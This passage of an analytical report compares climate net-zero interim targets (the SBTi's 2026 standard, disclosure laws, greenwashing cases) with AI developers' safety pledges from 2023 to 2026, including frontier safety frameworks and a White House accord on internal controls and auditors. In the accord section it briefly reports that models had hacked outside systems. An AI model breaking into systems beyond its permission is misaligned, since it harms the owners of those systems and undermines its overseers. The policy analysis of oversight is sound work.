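Dietz and Hastreiter recommend that investors and regulators pay more attention to interim targets, but they did not test whether such targets work. The studies of validated targets don't isolate the effect of interim targets either. SBTi approval combines a near-term date with a minimum cut, an outside check, a public register and annual reporting. If a company's emissions fall by an extra 1 per cent a year after approval, any of these could be the cause.

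None of these studies directly tests the effect of interim targets by comparing companies with the same net-zero date and similar records, only some of which also had an interim target. The nearest evidence is from Coqueret and colleagues, who included the number of years to a company's closest target among the possible influences on its emissions. They found that companies with nearer deadlines did not cut emissions significantly faster. The figures for total emissions leaned slightly in the expected direction, but not enough for them to treat the result as significant.

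Earlier research on companies' own targets gives no clearer support for short deadlines. Sun and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Dahlmann and co-authors that associated larger cuts with targets that had longer time frames, were more ambitious or covered total emissions. The association doesn't show that distant deadlines motivate companies better, because companies choose their own deadlines, and some choose short ones for targets they have nearly met.

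Checks on reported emissions may matter more than the deadline. Coqueret and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Berg and co-authors, who found that the reductions among companies with approved targets came mainly from those that had also hired a third party to verify their carbon accounts. Companies that pay for verification may be more serious about cutting emissions, so this finding has the same selection problem as the others. But Berg and co-authors also found that companies often underestimate their emissions without outside checks, which is a reason to distrust unverified progress reports.

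The case for interim targets therefore rests much more on detecting failure than on any proven effect on emissions. Jiang and colleagues could sort 1,041 companies by outcome because each had named a percentage, a base year and a date that, unlike 2050, had already passed. But they had to reconstruct many of the results from old questionnaires, because almost a third of the companies had stopped mentioning their targets and no outside body had made them explain why.

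## 2026: a revised standard and disclosure required by law

Under the 2021 standard, a company with a validated target faced no formal review when the target fell due. SBTi (2026) added such a review in Version 2.0 of its Corporate Net-Zero Standard, published on 11 June 2026. This time the board followed the procedure it had bypassed in the dispute over carbon credits. SBTi's *Corporate Net-Zero Standard V2.0 Main Changes Document* (2026) records two public consultations, approval by the Technical Council on 8 May and adoption by the board on 21 May. S&P Global (2026) reports that the SBTi also surveyed 323 companies and ran pilot tests with 50.

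### Rules by company size and country

Version 2.0 sorts companies into two categories. Category A includes any company with a turnover of at least €450 million or at least 1,000 staff, wherever it is based. In high-income countries it also includes companies that emit at least 10,000 tonnes a year in scopes 1 and 2, or that reach two of three lower thresholds: €50 million in turnover, €25 million in assets and 250 staff. All other companies are in Category B. A firm with 800 staff and a turnover of €100 million would be in Category A in Germany and Category B in India.

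Category B companies don't have to set scope 3 targets, publish their transition plans or pay for an outside check of their base-year emissions. The lighter rules apply where the SBTi is growing fastest. Eco-Business' *Climate standards group SBTi launches new net zero rules to help Asia* reports that Asia had 36 per cent of all companies with validated targets by April 2026.

Brackwell, the fictional washing machine maker, emits enough to be in Category A if its parent company is in a high-income country. Its board would have to accept overall accountability for the targets and approve a transition plan. The plan must set out actions and dates for the near-term targets and name the outside conditions they depend on, such as new technology or government policy. Brackwell would normally have 15 months after validation to publish it. The validator checks that the plan contains the required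 elements, but not whether it would work. The SBTi only recommends that companies lobby consistently with their targets, whereas the UN expert group wanted a ban on lobbying against ambitious climate policy.

### Separate targets for each scope

Near-term targets now normally run for five years. Brackwell would need separate targets for scope 1 and scope 2, so it could no longer use electricity certificates to make up for emissions from its gas ovens. The criteria in SBTi (2026) also exclude certificates from generators that started up or had a major refit more than 15 years earlier, and normally require the generator to be in a region whose grid can deliver power to the buyer.

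These rules only partly close the gap. Brackwell can choose a target for its share of low-carbon electricity instead of one for scope 2 emissions, and can still buy certificates separately from the power. It can also match them to its electricity use over a whole year, so certificates for solar power generated at noon in July can cover a night shift in December. Earlier drafts would have phased in hourly matching for large users. In the final version, Category A companies only have to report their hourly figure, and only for regional grids where they use at least 10 gigawatt-hours a year. *The SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard v2.0* (Hans and Mooldijk, 2026), a review for NewClimate Institute, calls this a missed opportunity.

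For scope 1, a company can choose a straight-line cut in total emissions, a cut in emissions per unit of output, or an asset-transition target, a new option that follows a schedule for retiring or converting equipment. If Brackwell's two largest gas ovens are due for replacement in 2033 and 2038, its emissions under an asset-transition target could stay almost flat until 2033 and then fall in two steps.

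Cutting emissions in one late step releases more carbon dioxide overall than cutting them steadily. The SBTi lets a company base its schedule on a carbon budget, a set of milestones (such as a date after which it buys no more gas ovens), or both. Under a budget, Brackwell has to make up for a late start with deeper cuts afterwards, but milestones alone don't limit its total emissions. Any company that uses such a schedule must publish its transition plan at validation, without the 15-month grace period, and set a long-term scope 1 target for 2050 at the latest.

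Brackwell's scope 3 targets must cover every category that makes up at least 5 per cent of its scope 3 emissions, apart from some permitted exclusions. It could promise an absolute cut, or that a growing share of its suppliers and customers will have science-based targets of their own. It might meet the second kind of target even if its scope 3 emissions stayed the same. Hans and Mooldijk know of little evidence that such targets work.

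The SBTi now requires companies to set an interim target but no longer requires a net-zero target, although their transition plan must be consistent with net zero by 2050. This is a smaller change than it sounds, because the SBTi already validated near-term targets on their own under separate criteria, which Version 2.0 absorbs.

### The five-year cycle and the transition dates

After validation, a company reports its progress every year, including any serious barriers and what it is doing about them. When its targets fall due, it compares its results with each target separately and submits the comparison to a validation body recognised by the SBTi. The body must complete this end-of-cycle assessment within 12 months. The company sets new targets for the next five years and can submit them from 24 months before the old ones end until 12 months afterwards.

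Hans and Mooldijk describe this as a move from validating targets to verifying progress, but the SBTi states that neither it nor the validation bodies independently verify emissions data. Category A companies must hire an independent assurance provider to check their base-year figures and final progress assessment. The minimum is limited assurance, which is less thorough than the "reasonable" assurance auditors give on financial accounts. Brackwell would also report in the years between, but for those years it would only have to state whether anyone had checked the figures.

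Validation against Version 2.0 opens in early 2027. The standard gives its effective date as 1 February, while the Main Changes document gives 31 January. Companies can keep submitting targets under the previous version, 1.3.1, until 31 January 2028 according to *Introducing the SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0* (Watson, 2026), or until the end of 2027 according to the standard's own summary. Companies with 2030 targets can keep them, and should set targets for 2030 to 2035 from 2028 onward.

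### The best-efforts rule

A company that misses a target can stay in the system if it made its best efforts. By the SBTi's definition, that means taking every necessary and appropriate step that it can control or influence, and managing the outside conditions on which its targets depend. After a miss, a Category A company must:

- report the result for each target, with a full inventory of scopes 1, 2 and 3 and independent assurance of the figures behind its assessment;
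- explain the barriers that held it back, and what it has done or plans to do about them;
- demonstrate that it used the measures available to it and took credible action to overcome the barriers.

Suppose Brackwell's scope 1 emissions are 20,000 tonnes in 2030. A straight line to zero in 2050 gives a target of 15,000 for 2035, but the company emits 18,000 that year because the local grid operator could not supply enough power for its new electric ovens. Brackwell could explain the miss by showing its application for a connection, its order for the ovens and the cuts it made elsewhere. It would still have missed the target, because the SBTi does not let barriers alter the measured result. The SBTi recommends that companies buy carbon removals after a miss, but these don't count towards the target either.

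Brackwell would then start a new line from 18,000 tonnes. To reach zero by 2050 it would have to cut 1,200 tonnes a year instead of 1,000, which is what the SBTi means when it warns that higher emissions lead to steeper cuts in the next cycle. But its target for 2040 would be 12,000 tonnes, up from 10,000 on the original line. It would still reach zero by 2050, but by then it would have emitted about 230,000 tonnes instead of 200,000, and it would not have to make up for the extra 30,000.

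The rule's strictness will depend on the validation bodies. If Brackwell wants credit for action elsewhere in its industry, it has to prove that structural constraints prevented action closer to its own operations, and cost alone does not qualify. But the SBTi defines a "feasible" action as commercially achievable on reasonable terms by the norms of the industry. If most appliance makers still use gas ovens, Brackwell could argue that replacing its own was not yet feasible.

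The SBTi intends to set minimum progress criteria, in a separate Assurance Manual, for companies that want new targets after their first cycle. The standard itself sets no shortfall at which a company would lose its place. The UN expert group wanted a stricter rule, under which a company that missed an interim target would lose the label "net zero aligned" whatever the reason. The SBTi's rule is fairer to a company that misses its target because of its grid operator, but it requires judging effort rather than comparing two numbers. According to Watson, companies that already have targets can use the best-efforts approach immediately, before any of them has gone through the new assessment.

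### Whether the 1.5°C wording has gone

*SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0 published*, a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May, says that the new version removes the wording on limiting warming to 1.5°C. That is true of the rules for setting targets, which require targets to follow "eligible net-zero pathways". The glossary defines a net-zero pathway by its date, 2050 or earlier, and mentions no temperature. However, the SBTi's mission statement, near the front of the document, still refers to international efforts to limit warming to 1.5°C by the end of the century.

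A date is a weaker test because it doesn't limit total emissions along the way. The SBTi sets out the technical details in a separate document on methods and pathways, so the approved pathways may still come from 1.5°C scenarios. But the requirement seems somewhat looser for companies that choose a straight line. A firm that emitted 1 million tonnes in 2020 and kept to the SBTi's 2021 minimum would emit 748,000 tonnes in 2026 and then have to cut another 42,000 a year. A straight line from 748,000 tonnes in 2026 to zero in 2050 requires a cut of about 31,000 a year.

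Slaughter and May suggest that the SBTi probably introduced the new flexibility because economies and policies are departing from a 1.5°C path. The SBTi gives a different reason in its foreword.

### The case for flexibility and the case against

In the foreword, the SBTi's chair, Francesco Starace, argues that meeting targets has proved harder than setting them. Companies told the SBTi they had set targets in good faith, then found that they could not control their suppliers, the technology was not available at scale, or their equipment was not due for replacement until after the target date. He concludes that a standard ignoring these barriers would help neither the companies nor the transition. More than 11,000 companies have validated targets, so a rule that expelled everyone who missed one could remove many companies that were still cutting emissions.

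The removals of March 2024 give this argument some support, since many of the companies removed blamed scope 3. But the SBTi also has an interest in keeping its members, because part of its income comes from validation fees. Watson's figure is that 90 per cent of companies with science-based targets report a positive effect on their business, which is weak evidence about their emissions.

The new treatment of certificates is a compromise on the question that divided the SBTi in 2024. If Brackwell's suppliers can't yet make low-carbon steel, Brackwell may be able to buy certificates from a mill that already makes it and count them towards its scope 3 target. Brackwell must report the certificates separately from its own emissions and can't claim them as emissions reductions. Carbon credits still don't count towards targets.

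Companies can earn separate recognition for funding climate projects, including through carbon credits, but the cost varies widely by level. With emissions of 1 million tonnes a year, Brackwell would need to spend $80 million a year to reach the "Leadership" level. The "Engaged" level requires it to cover only 1 per cent of its emissions, which would cost $100,000 a year at an invented price of $10 a credit. From 2035, Category A companies will have to support carbon removals, starting at 1 per cent of their emissions.

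Hans and Mooldijk call Version 2.0 a mature framework and welcome the transition plans, but object that validation may no longer separate ambitious targets from those that meet only the most basic requirements. For example, two appliance makers could both advertise validated targets even if one had promised to cut its scope 3 emissions and the other had promised only to recruit suppliers with targets. Hans and Mooldijk fear that the SBTi will become a campaign to mobilise as many companies as possible and stop identifying the leaders.

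Hans and Mooldijk's best example is from the old standard, which gave the ultra-fast fashion company Shein the same 1.5°C validation as H&M Group, although they consider Shein's strategy much weaker. The label was therefore already a poor guide to quality, and Version 2.0 adds more ways to earn it. Companies must publish the method, the emissions covered and any exclusions, so an analyst can still tell the targets apart, but a bank or customer that looks only for the label can't. Hans and Mooldijk want stricter standards for individual industries, such as required sales shares for electric cars.

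### From a questionnaire to legal duties

The SBTi can make annual reporting a condition of validation, but a company can avoid it by leaving. For most of the past two decades, the main source of comparable data was CDP's questionnaire, which companies could decline to answer or answer only in part. Governments have since made some of the same disclosures compulsory, as the UN expert group had urged, but have narrowed or delayed several of the new rules.

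The International Sustainability Standards Board issued IFRS S2, a standard for climate disclosure to investors, in June 2023. It has legal force only in countries that adopt it. Australia's version applied first to the largest companies, for financial years starting in 2025. The European Union has its own rules under the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, and California has two laws, SB 253 and SB 261.

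| | Who reports | What | How often | Outside assurance | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFRS S2 | Set by each country | Climate risks, scopes 1 to 3, any targets and progress against them | Yearly, with the financial accounts | Set by each country; Australia is phasing it in | In force since January 2024 where adopted |
| EU directive | Companies with more than 1,000 staff and over €450 million in turnover | Material climate risks and effects, emissions, targets and any transition plan | Yearly | Limited | Narrowed in February 2026; new scope applies to financial years from 2027 |
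| SB 253 | Companies doing business in California with revenue over $1 billion | Scopes 1 and 2, then scope 3 from 2027 | Yearly | Limited, rising to reasonable for scopes 1 and 2 in 2030 | First deadline set for 10 August 2026 |
| SB 261 | Companies doing business in California with revenue over $500 million | Financial risks from climate change and measures to reduce them | Every two years | None | Appeals court blocked enforcement in November 2025, pending appeal |

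The EU scaled back its requirements the most. Its original directive would eventually have covered about 50,000 companies, and the new thresholds exclude the great majority of them. The thresholds are the same two figures that the SBTi uses for Category A, but the EU law applies only to companies that exceed both, while the SBTi requires only one. A firm with 1,200 staff and a turnover of €300 million would therefore have no EU reporting duty, but would face the SBTi's stricter rules if it volunteered. The EU also dropped its plan to raise the assurance requirement from limited to reasonable, and removed a duty in a related law for very large companies to adopt a climate transition plan. A company that has a plan must still describe it.

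In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a national climate disclosure rule in March 2024, suspended it when opponents sued, and stopped defending it in court a year later. That left California's laws the broadest in the country. Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce argue that these laws violate free speech by compelling companies to make statements. The appeals court that blocked SB 261 let SB 253 proceed while it considered the case. California's regulator did not require assurance in the first year of SB 253 and promised not to penalise incomplete reports from companies that had made a good-faith effort.

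None of these laws requires a company to set an interim target. IFRS S2 comes closest to addressing the silence that Jiang and colleagues found, because a company that has set a climate target must disclose any interim targets and its performance against each one. It must also explain any revisions and state whether a third party has validated the target. SB 253 requires only emissions figures, but if Brackwell had published a target for 2030, a journalist could compare it with the legally required figure for that year, even if Brackwell never mentioned the target again.

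### Liability for misleading claims

A company can also face legal action over what it chooses to say. The SBTi warns companies that they remain responsible for the accuracy of their public claims and that meeting its standard does not guarantee compliance with the law.

Consumer law in many countries prohibits advertising likely to mislead an ordinary buyer. In October 2025 a Paris court applied this rule to TotalEnergies, in a case brought in 2022 by Greenpeace France, Friends of the Earth France and Notre Affaire à Tous. The oil company had told customers that it aimed to reach carbon neutrality by 2050 and be a major player in the energy transition, while it continued to expand oil and gas production. The court found that these statements could mislead consumers about the extent of the company's commitments, and ordered it to remove them from its website. It rejected the campaigners'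 complaints about statements on natural gas and biofuels.

The court could rule before 2050 because it compared the pledge with the company's conduct at the time. TotalEnergies had to change its statements and pay small sums in damages, but the court did not order it to produce less oil.

A newer EU directive applies more directly to long-term promises. From 27 September 2026, member states must prohibit companies from advertising future environmental performance to consumers unless they have made clear, public commitments backed by a detailed, realistic plan. The plan must include measurable, dated targets, and an independent expert must check it regularly and publish the findings. Brackwell could still keep "net zero by 2050" as a private ambition but could not advertise it to European customers without interim targets.

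Securities law protects investors and usually requires more proof. In the United States, investors who sue for fraud generally have to show that a company knowingly or recklessly made a false statement about something important, and that they lost money as a result. Forecasts get extra protection if the company adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. A missed target is therefore weak grounds for a lawsuit, particularly if the company had listed the conditions the target depended on, as Version 2.0 requires. Brackwell would be at greater legal risk if it told investors in 2029 that it was on course for its 2030 target when its own meter readings showed it was not.

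## AI safety pledges from 2023 to 2026

In July 2023, eight months after the UN expert group published its rules for net-zero pledges, seven AI developers gave the White House a set of voluntary safety commitments. Developers made more promises over the next three years, some alone and some in groups. The table compares five of the main pledges, none of which sets a penalty for breaking it.

| Pledge | Date | Metric | Reporting duty |
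|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | None | None | Publish reports on new models, but not on progress with the commitments |
| OpenAI's computing power for superalignment, July 2023 | July 2027 | 20% of the computing power secured by July 2023 | None |
| Anthropic's promise to pause, September 2023 | None, but a trigger: safeguards too weak for a model's abilities | Thresholds that Anthropic set itself | Notify the US government of models that need stronger security |
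| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | February 2025, for publishing a framework | Thresholds that each company sets itself | Publish the framework |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | None in the text; first dates added in December 2026 | None | Report to a committee of the company's own board |

### The White House commitments

The companies agreed to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on their models, study risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer. They also agreed to protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could copy and use to run the model. Eight more companies signed in September 2023 and Apple followed in July 2024, bringing the total to 16.

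The commitments have no deadline and last until regulations on the same issues come into force. The July version applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4, so a new model slightly weaker than GPT-4 was exempt. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best existing model.

In the seventh commitment, the companies "commit generally" to several aims, including "advancing AI safety research". This is much like the promise to invest in safety research, the earlier example of an open-ended pledge. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to find out whether the 16 companies had kept promises as loose as this one.

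The research team divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company runs a scheme to detect insider threats. For each company, they searched documents the company had published by the end of 2024 and ignored leaks and news reports. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363 of them, or 76 per cent. The whole team settled the rest by discussion and blamed much of the disagreement on the commitments' vague wording.

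The companies' individual scores average 52.5 per cent. The published abstract by Wang and colleagues gives the average as 52 per cent, and another version of the paper gives 53. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, and Apple scored lowest with 13.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent, with 11 of the 16 scoring 0. The main text of one version of the paper gives an average of 22.9 per cent, but this conflicts with the paper's other results. The commitment has three indicators, so the 16 companies could earn 48 points in total. If 11 earned none and nobody earned all three, the total can't exceed ten points, or 20.8 per cent.

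Some of the high scores mean little. The average score for labelling AI-generated sound and images was 92 per cent, partly because half the companies made no models that generate either and received the points automatically. Companies also earned a point for taking a constructive step even if they did something else that undermined the same aim. Meta, for example, got credit for protecting children because it worked with child safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

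### Why silence and failure look the same

A score of 0 meant the researchers found no document showing that a company had met the indicator. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a company could keep the other seven and still score 0 on them.

A developer that closely monitors its staff for signs of theft but keeps the details secret would score 0 for detecting insider threats, the same as a developer that does no monitoring. Wang and colleagues found evidence of an insider-threat detection scheme only at Anthropic, and their method can't show how many of the other 15 companies monitor staff secretly and how many don't monitor them at all. A score of 1 has a related weakness, because it relies on the company's own description of its practices.

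Jiang and colleagues could still check many climate targets against companies' reported emissions after the companies stopped talking about the targets. Outsiders have no comparable data on how well AI developers protect their model weights.

A lack of disclosure is stronger evidence of inaction for some commitments than for others. A developer has a good reason not to publish details of its security, since they could help a thief. It has no such reason to hide a reward for reporting flaws, which works only if outsiders know about it. Yet eight companies scored 0 on that commitment too, and the average score was 34 per cent. Those scores probably reflect a failure to act in most cases.

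The companies with the best scores may just have been better at publishing what they did. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for the largest developers, averaged 74 per cent, and the other ten companies averaged 41. Some of the ten also had little to report on certain points because they mostly don't develop their own models. The scores also don't show whether the pledge changed anything, since a company could get credit for work it would have done anyway. Wang and colleagues suggest that, about six months after making a commitment, companies should publish a report on what they did to fulfil it. On that schedule, the first seven companies would have reported by January 2024.

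A yes-or-no score also can't show that a company has cut back its efforts. OpenAI missed five of the 30 indicators but earned the point for advancing safety research, even though it disbanded its best-known safety research team in May 2024, during the scoring period.

### OpenAI's superalignment pledge

OpenAI had announced its superalignment team in July 2023, the same month as the first White House commitments. The team was to make sure that AI systems much more capable than people still do what people intend. OpenAI promised to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over the next four years. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, and Jan Leike led the team.

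This pledge was much easier to check than a general promise to support safety research, because OpenAI can measure how much computing power it gives researchers, who need it to run experiments on large models. But the company didn't publish the total on which the 20 per cent was based, set any interim dates or promise to report progress.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, ten months after the announcement, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote publicly that his group had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never given it anything close to 20 per cent and had repeatedly turned down its requests for compute. OpenAI said it disbanded the team to integrate the work more deeply across its research groups.

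According to Fortune, the team was also unsure how to calculate its share. It might have been 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or just 1 or 2 per cent at first, with most of the total in the last year. Under the last interpretation, OpenAI could provide very little until 2026 and still claim to be on schedule, much like a company with only a 2050 target. With an interim target for July 2024, OpenAI would have had to choose an interpretation.

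In August 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the promise differently, as a commitment to give at least 20 per cent of OpenAI's computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company. He presented this as what OpenAI had said in July 2023. The new version could require more computing power, because the share was no longer tied to the amount secured by that date. If OpenAI had 100 units then and 1,000 units later, the original promise would require 20 units in total, while the new version could require 200.

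But the new version could also require less work on superalignment, because any safety effort would count, including routine product checks that OpenAI had to carry out anyway. Unlike a company with an SBTi-approved target, OpenAI did not have to recalculate its target after such a change.

The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could in principle still provide the promised computing power, although not to the team it created for the purpose. The case shows that a number and a date alone don't let outsiders tell whether a company is on track. If Fortune's sources are right, OpenAI fell behind in the first year, but outsiders learned this only because people who knew the team talked to a journalist.

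### The Seoul deadline

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the next pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which had a nearer deadline and an easier task. Sixteen companies agreed to the commitments, and four more joined later. The law firm Freshfields thought it particularly significant that both American and Chinese companies took part.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) quotes the main terms. Companies would assess the risks of their most advanced models, set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain what they would do if a model reached one. In the extreme case, they would "not … develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep the risk below the threshold. They also had to publish a frontier safety framework covering these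 points before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

Several companies published their frameworks shortly before the deadline. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written during the Paris summit, lists new frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42. Google DeepMind updated its existing framework. The timing suggests that the deadline, or the prospect of attending the summit without a framework, pushed some companies to finish.

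METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps a list of the signatories and their documents. An early version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed 11 frameworks, including a draft from xAI, but none from the chipmaker Nvidia. Nvidia later published one, and xAI replaced its draft. By December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed 12 companies with frameworks, which left eight of the 20 signatories without one. The version online in June 2026 still listed 12, though METR may not have rechecked every company since December.

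The count depends on what qualifies as a framework. Two of the eight signatories that METR did not list had published related documents. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices such as phones. Counting both would raise the total from 12 to 14. The other six, including the French developer Mistral and all three Chinese signatories, had published nothing that METR could list. The Seoul signatories had no body like the SBTi to decide what qualified, and METR says that listing a framework does not mean it endorses the content.

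The frameworks are mostly weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored all 12 and found that a company that copied the best practice from each of its peers would reach only 54 per cent, three times the median, which implies a median of about 18 per cent. Vague wording often made it hard to tell whether a company had kept its commitments. The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, reported a week after the summit that most of the original 16 signatories had missed at least one part of the promise. Those that fell short included Meta and xAI, which had both just published frameworks.

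A company could therefore meet the deadline with a poor document, much as Hans and colleagues gave companies credit for an interim target of any size. Publishing a framework is also weak evidence of a company's overall record. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked Mistral last on safety, but it also gave xAI a failing grade. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and its grades are based on reviewers' judgements.

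The Seoul commitments set no penalty for companies that published nothing. California has since passed a law requiring large developers to publish and follow a safety framework.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic worked with METR on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety framework, and published it in September 2023. The company promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The analyst Holden Karnofsky called the promises in such frameworks "if-then commitments".

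The policy did lead to action at least once. In May 2025 Anthropic could not clearly rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had reached a threshold, so it applied the stronger protections its policy required for that level. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic improved the security of the model's weights and made the model harder to trick into giving dangerous answers. The threshold served partly as a deadline, although Anthropic itself judged both whether the model had reached it and whether the protections were good enough.

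With version 3.0 of the policy in February 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise to pause and introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap. Zhang and colleagues report that the company cited collective action problems. The reasoning is that a company that pauses alone bears all the disadvantages of pausing while its rivals continue. If those rivals have weaker safeguards, the pause might leave the most capable models in less careful hands. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

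The UN expert group argued for regulation partly because of the same worry, and Barclays gave a related reason for leaving the Net-Zero Banking Alliance.

Still, Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023, and it could have made the pause conditional on similar promises from other developers from the start. The condition it added later is also hard for outsiders to check, because they would need to know what unreleased models its competitors have and decide how large a lead is "significant".

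METR's policy director saw the change as evidence that society is unprepared for catastrophic risks from AI. He also worried that without yes-or-no thresholds, risks could build up gradually through a "frog-boiling effect". Anthropic had also signed the Seoul commitments, which include a promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it can't keep below its thresholds, but nobody is responsible under those commitments for deciding whether a company's revised framework still satisfies that promise.

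Wildeford describes a similar reversal at Google. In 2018, after employee protests, the company announced that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It removed that commitment in early 2025, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape. Neither promise had an end date, so each company was in effect promising to keep it under conditions it could not foresee. A two- or three-year pledge with a public review at the end would have been easier to keep, and outsiders would have known when to ask whether the company meant to renew it.

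### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Several developers had recently disclosed that their models had hacked outside systems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out four layers of oversight:

- Controls inside the company monitor what its models can do in areas such as cybersecurity and biological threats, and ensure that they don't break into systems in unintended ways.
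- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator makes the same check from outside.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives both sets of findings.

The Accord assigns responsibility more clearly than the earlier pledges, since it requires a board committee to oversee the controls. But it requires no public report, and it leaves each company to find its own auditor and testing method. The auditor assesses whether the controls operate "as intended", so a weak control could pass if it does what the company designed it to do.

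Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’* explains that the Accord has no legal force and gives the government no new power to fine a company or block a model. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* notes that companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised them before. According to the Accord, it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law.

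A voluntary promise can still have legal effects. Courts often judge whether a company was negligent by comparing it with similar companies. Wildeford argues that if most large developers follow a safety practice, a court could treat another developer's failure to follow it as evidence of negligence. The argument is stronger for a specific practice, such as hiring an outside auditor, than for a general aim like robust controls.

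The accord's original text contained no dates. Administration officials and the signatories set some deadlines at a meeting on 3 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review its compliance.

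These dates came about nine weeks after the signing, whereas the UN expert group allowed companies a year for their first climate targets. They cover setting up the system rather than any safety result. An outsider could fairly easily check whether a company had hired an auditor if the company named the auditor. The minimum standards are harder to judge because they are internal and no company has to publish them.

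### Promises kept with and without a deadline

Twelve of the 20 Seoul signatories, or 60 per cent, published a framework, including Nvidia, which was late. The average score for the undated White House commitments was close, at 52 per cent, but it measures something different. It is the share of 30 yes-or-no questions on which researchers found evidence that companies had acted on promises ranging from securing model weights to protecting children.

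Ten companies signed both pledges, which allows a slightly better comparison. Eight of them published a Seoul framework, and their White House scores average 67.5 per cent. The other two, IBM and Inflection, average 45 per cent. The companies that met the dated Seoul promise also tended to do better on the undated White House ones. This suggests that differences between the companies, such as their size or how much safety work they publish, explain the results at least as much as the deadline does. But with only two companies in the second group, one unusual score could produce the gap.

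The Seoul deadline's clearest benefit was exposing the companies that published nothing. METR could name them from public information alone. Nobody could make a similar list for the White House commitments because, without a deadline, a company that had done nothing could always say it intended to act later.

OpenAI's superalignment pledge also had a date, but its results look worse than those of the Seoul commitments. Writing a safety framework, as the Seoul commitments required, takes a few employees a few months, whereas the fifth of its computing power that OpenAI pledged could otherwise train or run products. This difference in cost could explain the results, so they don't show that near deadlines work and distant ones fail. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, which had no date but could have been the most expensive pledge of all, so cost explains that case at least as well as the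 missing date does.

Five pledges, made largely by the same few companies, are not enough evidence to tell these explanations apart. It would take at least one burdensome promise, with a near date and published figures, to show whether a deadline can make a developer do something it would rather not do. The Accord's first deadlines will not test this, because a company can form a team and hire an auditor without slowing its research.

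## Interim targets for AI safety: what to measure and when

A developer that makes a burdensome safety promise with a near date and published figures has to choose what to measure and when. In the second half of 2026, developers and their critics made several proposals, mostly under the name "pacing". Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, use the word to mean controlling when developers build AI systems above a given level of capability. In November, Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complained that no one knew what pacing meant or how it would work. Climate targets can help fill in the details. The comparison here draws on the records of climate and AI safety pledges separately and does not rely on any published comparison of them.

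### Tonnes add up, risks don't

A tonne of carbon dioxide from Brackwell's paint ovens warms the planet as much as a tonne from its supplier's steelworks. Companies can therefore add up their emissions, and the SBTi could derive a firm's target from a global carbon budget. If one of Brackwell's factories emits 1,000 tonnes too many, another can make up for it by emitting 1,000 tonnes less.

AI risk has no agreed unit and no equivalent of a carbon budget. A model that refuses 9,999 of every 10,000 requests for help with a biological weapon has an excellent refusal rate, but the one answer it gives could lead to a catastrophe that no number of refusals would make up for.

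Cuts in emissions also tend to last. Once Brackwell has replaced a gas oven with an electric one, the oven stays electric. An AI safeguard, however, can weaken even if the developer changes nothing, because attackers keep looking for ways around it. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic promises to keep its protections as rigorous as they are now, but says it can't guarantee a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

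The nearest thing to a common unit in the recent proposals is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. If p is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next, then:

**perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)**

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that always gave the right continuation a probability of 1 in 10 would have a perplexity of 10. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, calls perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ" and proposes using it, alongside other evaluations, to set capability thresholds for the whole industry.

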